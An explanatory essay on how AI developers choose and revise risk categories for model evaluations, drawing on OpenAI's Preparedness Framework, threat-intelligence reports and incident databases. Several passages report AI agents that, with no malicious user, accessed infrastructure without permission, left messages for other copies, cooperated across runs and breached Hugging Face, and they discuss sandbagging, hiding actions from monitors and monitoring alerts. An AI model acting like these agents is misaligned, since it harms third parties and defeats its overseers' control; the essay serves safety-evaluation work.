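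Two of the four cases had no malicious user, so a list of threat actors needs an entry for cases where nobody intends harm. A test for this entry gives the model an ordinary but impossible task and access it shouldn't use, then records what it does. OpenAI built a test of this kind after the incident to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A developer that tested only the public product might therefore have seen almost none of this behavior, while the agents in its own research systems behaved quite differently.

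### Combinations of hazards, sessions and actors

A set of tests can also miss a threat whose parts all fit existing categories. Evaluators need different tests for combinations of hazards, combinations of models or sessions, and combinations of actors.

Hazards combine when one plan draws on several entries in a list. Testing all 66 pairs of AILuminate's 12 categories separately would take a lot of work, but a single scenario that involves four categories covers six pairs. Each category must be paired with 11 others, and each scenario pairs it with only three, so it must appear in at least four scenarios. Twelve well-chosen scenarios are enough to cover all 66 pairs. Software testers use the same method to find faults that appear only when two settings interact.

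Although the systematic design saves effort, some of its groups of four will make no sense as a plan, and when a model fails, the evaluator will need further tests to find which pair was responsible. It is usually better to start with pairs that have occurred together in real cases, then use the systematic design to look for other pairs.

A person can also split a harmful project across models or sessions so that each part looks harmless. Tests of single answers can't detect this, so the evaluator has to judge what the person would have at the end of the whole project, including any help they could easily get from other models. Safeguards need a matching test of whether the developer can connect related activity over days and across accounts. No developer can see what its customers do on a competitor's model, so companies also need a way to warn one another.

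Actors combine when one group continues an attack that another started. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. In such a case, an evaluator who ends the test once the intruders have copied some files would underestimate the harm, because the group that does most of the damage may never use the model. A threat profile should include anyone who might buy or take over what the first group obtained.

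The partners may also be copies of the model. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did things together that they could not have done alone. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and an agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A lone agent makes all three about once in a million attempts. If 700 agents share what they find and their chances are independent, the group has a 99.7% chance of making all three. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so the real figure would be lower, but a test of a single agent could still greatly underestimate the group's chance of success.

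In AISI's runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Tests that treat each run as independent therefore need a check that the runs are separate. It is also worth letting agents cooperate in some tests, inside a closed system, to measure how much difference cooperation makes.

### Ways to find a missing category

Open-ended exploration by experts is the most direct method. The evaluator gives them access to the model and a broad harm to think about, and withholds the list of categories until they have finished. The group should include people who know the targets as well as experts in methods of attack. A software maintainer might have thought of pressure from fake contributors sooner than a specialist in software flaws.

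Two groups working separately can also roughly estimate how many routes to harm both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose one group finds 30 routes, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second group found 60% of the first group's routes, so if its 24 routes are also 60% of all routes, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, which leaves about four that neither group found. But if both groups have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

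Records of real use can reveal misuse that experts don't imagine. Software can group conversations by similarity alone, and people can then inspect the groups that fit no existing category. The conversations should include a sample that the safety filters passed, because those that the filters blocked already match a category. Privacy rules limit how closely staff can examine conversations. Some misuse may be too rare to form a group, and there are no central records for models that people run on their own computers.

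Anthropic studied a narrower set of records, from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration (how well people get AI tools and agents to work together) now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. An evaluator could use this finding to revise a list of actors, because profiles that rank attackers by programming skill might put a poor programmer with a good system of agents in the wrong tier.

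Developers' threat-intelligence reports describe misuse their investigators have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Only cyber operations and biological misuse match the two misuse categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An evaluator who tests only for the worst harms would have no category for the other five.

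The report's cases also show which categories combine in practice. Anthropic links one network to an exiled Iranian opposition group and reports that the network collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran. The network apparently used the profiles to tailor its political messages. If a surveillance test stops once the model has written a profile, and an influence test begins with a message to a general audience, neither test measures how much the profile improves the message.

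Such reports also have gaps. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. It also sees only what people do with its own models. It found one political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed related activity on its own platform. If neither company had been looking for political campaigns, the case might never have appeared in a report.

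Incident databases draw on news coverage, so they aren't limited to one company's customers. An evaluator can assign each new incident to a category and count those that fit none. Having two people do this independently helps check the categories. If they often disagree about where an incident belongs, the boundary between two categories is probably in the wrong place.

The scheme should also have a residual category for results that fit no other entry, with a named person responsible for it. That person needs time to investigate, a budget for tests and the authority to stop an evaluation. Otherwise, an odd result can go no further than the people who noticed it. For example, in late May 2026 an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not realise what the messages meant, and the cyber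 evaluations resumed before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to such signals and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This should help with conduct that the monitoring software flags as dangerous. The owner of a residual category has the harder job of deciding what to do about results that seem strange but not yet dangerous.

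If the residual category grows from holding 5% of unexpected findings one year to 25% the next, the structure is becoming outdated. If it stays empty, staff may be forcing every result into an existing category.

### What developers and researchers name, and what happens

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that people name with the harms reported in the news. It takes developers' views from model cards, the descriptions that people and companies often publish with their models on Hugging Face. The team examined about 460,000 cards and extracted 37,401 mentions of risk, many of them copied from other cards. They compared these with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports.

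| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers, whose share for malicious use is less than a fifth of the share among incidents. It is weaker for researchers, because a language model sorted the incidents into categories and may have put too many under malicious use. When the team tested the model on the 967 MIT risks, it put 32 of them (about 3%) under malicious use that human coders had put elsewhere. A similar error rate among the incidents could explain more than half of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents. Rao and colleagues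 note that many of the 32 weren't clear mistakes, because the categories overlap.

The percentages also measure different things. A researcher may describe fraud once in a list of 50 risks, while a database records every newsworthy fraud separately. Most people who publish models on Hugging Face don't evaluate the most capable models for misuse, so their silence about misuse doesn't show that large developers overlook it.

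The breakdown of malicious use, which accounts for 22% of all incidents, is more helpful to an evaluator. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence make up 7%, which leaves very little for cyberattacks and weapons. If evaluators divided their budget in proportion to incidents, they would spend almost nothing on biological weapons, but testing only for catastrophes would neglect the misuse that people report most often.

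### Whether the focus on CBRN leaves out military targeting

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object to concentrating on CBRN weapons at all. They argue that policymakers have built rules around hypothetical weapons while neglecting ways armed forces already use AI, including for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and target selection. They cite as a precedent Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. None is a foundation model, but Khlaaf and colleagues point to proposals to use commercial foundation models for similar work.

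Developers train general-purpose models on large amounts of personal data about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the internet or bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that material gathered for advertising or search could therefore become a source for surveillance and target lists. Yet developers and governments don't treat personal data the way they treat information about weapons. The researchers think limiting computing power or the release of a model's weights won't solve the problem, because outsiders can extract training data from a model through its ordinary answers. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and they suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

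Developers and biosecurity researchers who favour the narrower focus reply that testing takes scarce specialists and money, so it should focus on the worst outcomes. OpenAI gives this reason for its high bar, and Pannu and colleagues make a similar case for biology. A hypothetical example shows why this argument is serious. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI targeting tools were certain to cause 300 additional deaths a year, the biological risk would still be more than three times as large.

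But the size of a risk doesn't by itself determine which test to add next. If evaluators already have ten biology tests, an eleventh might reduce the biological risk by 0.1%, preventing one expected death. A first test of targeting might reduce the targeting risk by 1%, preventing three. With other numbers, the answer could change. The reply is a good argument for spending most of the budget on the worst outcomes, but not for spending nothing on the rest.

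Later evidence supports part of the critique. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a consultant for Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. In this real case of surveillance, one person did work that would once have required a team of engineers. But the consultant used the model to write software, so the case isn't evidence that personal data inside the model helped anyone choose a target, which was Khlaaf and colleagues' central concern.

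A test of targeting would need to score wrong answers differently from most misuse tests, which count them as evidence that the model is less dangerous. When a model helps select people for attack, a wrong answer can kill someone who was never the intended target. An evaluator could give the model scattered information about fictional people and ask it to identify and locate one of them. The evaluator would then report correct and false identifications separately. A model that often identifies the wrong person might still be very dangerous if a careless intelligence service used it, even if a careful one would find it useless.

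Adding a category for surveillance would not cover everything that Khlaaf and colleagues describe. A developer doesn't regard it as misuse when a military uses its model under contract. A misuse evaluation would cover a foreign army or a spyware company that broke the rules, but not an approved customer doing the same targeting work. Somebody would have to evaluate separately whether the system is accurate enough for that work and whether people can still overrule it.

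### What past cases can't tell an evaluator

The right test seems obvious once people know how a case ended. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for the retrospective analysis. The result is therefore weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, which OpenAI warns may not resemble this one.

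People also disagree about what they could have foreseen. One of the independent investigators published an account on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Yet nearly two years earlier, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked NIST to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). That was a good warning about agents in general, but the incident involved no misuse by a person, and it is easy to pick out a successful warning afterwards from the many that did not come true.

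The record of even a well-documented incident has gaps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the independent analysis ran to 91 pages but dealt mainly with a single week in July. METR says OpenAI set the review period to begin on June 26, so the analysis didn't cover the signals from May that OpenAI's staff had missed. METR's investigators also had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

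Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Rao and colleagues warn that media coverage may be biased and that slow harms rarely make the news because they are harder to trace. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under special conditions, so its 10 runs out of 122 are not a reliable estimate of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

Above all, evaluators can't use the number of past incidents to judge harms that have never happened. Mirror bacteria have harmed nobody, so an incident database would contain no cases of them, just as it would contain none of an imaginary danger. Evaluators can partly make up for this by asking outside experts to write plausible cases that haven't occurred and adding them to the coverage check. These cases need the same secrecy as real ones. Evaluators should also report the results separately, because some of the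 invented threats may be impossible.

The check is most convincing when it uses cases that haven't happened yet, because nobody can adjust the tests to fit them. An evaluator can freeze the categories and tests today, leave a copy with an outsider, and compare them a year later with what has happened since. CSIS already recommends repeating evaluations after release, because tests before release can't predict every risk, and evaluators could compare each new round with the frozen copy.

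## Adding, dropping and reporting categories

If a check against recent incidents turns up a risk that no test covers, the developer has to decide whether to give it a category of its own. Each new category costs money, because specialists have to write tests for it and repeat them on every new model.

OpenAI publishes its rules for this decision in the Preparedness Framework, and based them partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

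1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the high threshold that the framework sets for casualties and economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, people could not cause the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
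5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it once it has begun.

### What each criterion excludes

The first criterion excludes worries that nobody can connect to a severe harm. When OpenAI staff saw agents leaving messages without permission in May 2026, they could not explain how this might lead to thousands of deaths. Such findings need to be reported some other way. OpenAI has since adopted a scheme for disclosing unexpected behaviour before it knows the cause, according to LBCI's *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. OpenAI began with six cases, including systems that acted without permission or hid their errors. Disclosure lets outsiders investigate how the behaviour could cause harm, but it doesn't oblige anybody to build a test for it.

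The measurability criterion excludes risks that lack a good capability test, even if the danger is real. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons and tests whether they do.

The severity criterion excludes most fraud, non-consensual sexual images and an attack on a single hospital. It rarely changes the result, because the first criterion already requires a path to severe harm.

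A type of harm that already existed can still count as "net new". Ransomware existed in 2021, but the outcome is new if a lone amateur can now do what once took a gang, or if a gang can attack 500 hospitals for what it used to cost to attack five. The baseline also leaves out frontier AI, so OpenAI can't drop a category because a competitor's model already gives the same help. However, if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism.

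The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and that people can still repair, but slow harm counts if nobody could stop it. OpenAI uses this as part of its case for tracking AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research), which could produce new dangers faster than people can respond.

Requiring all five criteria keeps the list short but makes mistaken exclusions more likely. Suppose a risk meets all five, and assessors have an independent 80% chance of recognising each one. They would track the risk only 33% of the time. If any four were enough, they would track it 74% of the time, though they would also track more risks that don't deserve the effort.

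### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm.

| | Tracked categories | Research categories |
|---|---|---|
| Members | biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
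| Testing | for every release that the framework covers | OpenAI develops threat models and tests |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | none |
| Consequence | required safeguards | a "potential response" for each |

OpenAI's research list contains two kinds of capability. Some could cause severe harm directly, but OpenAI considers their threat models or tests too immature for tracking. Others, such as sandbagging, do no damage themselves but could make OpenAI's other tests or safeguards unreliable. Waiting for this second kind to mature is risky because the results for the tracked categories depend on them. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find a test method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

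OpenAI doesn't specify a deadline or test result for moving a capability from research to tracking. Long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction, was on the research list when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Tracking the capability might not have prevented the attack, but regular tests would have given OpenAI a better chance of correcting the estimate.

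The safeguards also differ between tracked categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. The planned response to long-range autonomy could extend this to other categories, because a model with long-range autonomy that was also High in any tracked category would need a report on such safeguards.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

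OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and did not make it a research category. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so OpenAI ended the tests while the results were getting worse.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what replaced its earlier approach to persuasion risks: the Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It also says that these risks don't meet the framework's criteria, but doesn't specify which criteria they fail.

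Persuasion seems to meet at least two of the five criteria. A model could plausibly cause many deaths by talking thousands of patients out of treatment. The risk is arguably also net new, since nobody in 2021 could hold a tailored conversation with each of a million people at low cost. Measurability is less clear. Researchers can easily test whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but that doesn't show whether a model could change an election. Severity is also uncertain, and influence campaigns usually take months, so the fifth criterion is probably the hardest to meet.

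Since then, the case for testing has strengthened. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AISI and Oxford reported in a preprint that AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans. This is good evidence that the capability exists, but it doesn't show that severe harm results. Persuasion can also be useful. Fortune cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

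Someone could therefore accept the preprint's findings and still think OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion. Leaving persuasion off the research list is much harder to justify, because a capability needs only the potential to contribute to severe harm to be included there. The blogger thezvi objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

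OpenAI's long-range autonomy category still covers part of persuasion. Its definition includes tricking people when an attack requires it, so a test could include persuading a hospital receptionist to reveal a password. The category would not cover a political campaign aimed at voters. Before dropping a category, a developer should list every threat profile that uses it and say which test will cover each one afterwards.

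### Whether repairable harm can wait

The best argument for the fifth criterion is that testing before release matters most when nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Suppose one capability would let criminals steal $10 million a month until the developer stops them, which takes six months. Another would let them do $5 billion of damage in a day. Catching the first before release saves $60 million and catching the second saves $5 billion, so a developer that can run only one test should test for the second capability.

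That calculation depends on how quickly somebody notices the harm. If nobody notices for five years, the slow theft costs $600 million. Persuasion is particularly hard to notice because people who have changed their minds rarely report it as an injury. They may not find out that a campaign misled them until after the election.

A harm can also be repairable in principle, but not by the developer. A company that runs its model as an online service can block an account or change the model, but one that has published the weights can't recall the copies. The same capability may therefore be remediable for one company and irremediable for another. OpenAI's appeal to solutions from society raises a similar problem, because it relies on governments, schools and other companies to act in time.

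The criterion is still a sensible way to set priorities if the developer names who would notice the harm, how long that would take and what they could do about it. A developer that can't name these should treat the harm as irremediable.

### One company with two frameworks

A developer can keep one set of categories for its own policy and another for regulators. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as applying relevant parts of its approach to specific legal duties, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation. Anthropic similarly has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

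OpenAI's two documents divide the risks differently:

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | tracked | three tiers, under CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research category | under CBRN, but not in the tier descriptions |
| Cyberattacks | tracked | three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | tracked | part of loss of control |
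| Autonomy and evading oversight | research categories | part of loss of control, with three exploratory tiers |
| Manipulation | not included | included, but with no defined tiers |

The main advantage is that a risk dropped from one list can stay on the other. In April 2025, according to Fortune, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU's code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code names harmful manipulation as a specified risk, which helps explain why OpenAI lists it for regulators after removing persuasion from its own policy. But OpenAI has not defined any level of manipulation that would trigger safeguards. A reader who saw only the list of risks might wrongly assume that OpenAI tests for all of them in the same way.

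The same finding can also have different consequences under two frameworks. Suppose a model reliably hides its actions from several kinds of monitoring. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, that is an example of Tier 2 for loss of control. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belongs to a research category with no threshold, although OpenAI would require stronger evidence for its safeguards if the model were also High or Critical in a tracked category. Even if both documents were accurate, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model had crossed a threshold.

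The two also follow different timetables. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns significant new information. It carries out a formal assessment for the Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The categories could therefore come to differ between reviews.

A company with two frameworks should publish a table like the one above and update it whenever either framework changes. For every category that appears in only one framework, the company should explain why and name the team responsible. It should also state which framework each test result applies to.

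### The missing rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates from 2023. The company described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only a response to the Hugging Face attack.

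OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026. Its *Safety* page lists an updated Model Spec and several other posts between October 7 and November 9, but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards from research to release and doesn't appear to announce one either.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, apparently under the old version. The company had already changed some practices. According to Constantin, new monitoring software examines every token (a short piece of text) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires the software for all reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models at least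 as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These changes concern safeguards, and OpenAI has not said whether the categories will change too. When the new version appears, readers should check whether persuasion has returned, whether long-range autonomy has thresholds, and whether there is a way to identify unknown risks. The 2023 version included one, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a database entry that a second editor had yet to check. Readers should compare the full text of both versions, because thezvi warns that the change log in the 2025 version is incomplete.

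The updated Model Spec affects persuasion more directly, because OpenAI now handles that risk partly through the Spec. One of its five values is human agency, which means models should help people make their own decisions. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new text. A rule against manipulation therefore can't replace testing whether the models manipulate people.

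OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, also proposes shared thresholds that don't depend on categories of harm. They would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A general measure like this could trigger extra scrutiny of a model whose dangers nobody has named. But evaluators would still need categories to know which dangers to look for.

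### What to report with each result

Readers can compare results across companies and years only if they know what each test covered. A useful report needs six entries for every result, as in this invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | patients die because hospitals can't treat them; severe above 50 deaths |
| Hazard | ransomware |
| Capability | spreads through a copy of a hospital network in 12 of 40 attempts, without refusals |
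| Actor | five criminals with $50,000 and one month |
| Baseline | last year's free model succeeds in 4 of 40 attempts; people with web search succeed in 1 of 40 |
| Known gaps | no deception of staff; no cooperation between agents; no estimate of how fast hospitals recover |

If an entry doesn't apply, the evaluator should say so. For example, an automated test of software flaws may have no particular threat actor, but if that entry were blank, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had considered one.

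When a category changes, the evaluator should run both the old and new tests on at least one model. Suppose last year's model scored 40% on the old cyber test and this year's model scores 60% on a new one. If this year's model scores 45% on the old test, most of the apparent rise comes from the change of questions. Using two models is better because it also shows whether both tests rank them in the same order.

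An evaluator that drops a category can still run a smaller test of it, perhaps with 100 questions instead of 1,000. If OpenAI had kept a small persuasion test and published the scores, readers could now compare its 2025 and 2026 models. A test is no longer worth running once every model gets nearly full marks, but the evaluator should keep the questions and results so that others can check past claims.

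The report should also state in advance what would trigger a revision. "Significant new information" is too vague, because a company can always decide that a finding wasn't significant. Clearer triggers could include a serious incident that fits no category, a test on which two successive models score above 95%, or an independent study in which AI outperforms experts at something the company doesn't track. Under the last trigger, OpenAI would have had to reconsider persuasion within a set time after the June 2026 preprint, though it would not have had to bring the category back.

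A trigger works only if someone is responsible for acting on it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Naming the person or group responsible for each category would let outsiders see whether the work continued after a reorganisation.

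### Signs that the categories no longer work

The clearest sign that an evaluation needs a new category is a residual category that keeps growing. Three odd incidents that share a cause probably justify adding one, though a single incident may not.

A category may never trigger any action because the risk is low, because the threshold is unreachable, or because people ignore the results. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its decisions. To check a threshold, an evaluator can give the same test to human experts who are known to have the dangerous skill. If the experts also fall short, the test can't show that a model is safe. If a model passes the threshold and nothing changes, the problem is in the decision process rather than the test.

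Labels can also mean different things at different companies. A person with a relevant science degree fits Anthropic's description of a basic technical background, but could not have taken part in most fields of Amazon's trial of non-experts. Companies can find such differences by exchanging a few anonymised results and classifying them separately. If their classifications differ, they should publish both definitions, even if each company keeps its own label.

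Research categories can stagnate. If a capability has been on the research list for two years without a new test or a clearer threat model, the company should either fund the work or explain why it has stopped. Otherwise the list gives the false impression that somebody is studying the risk.
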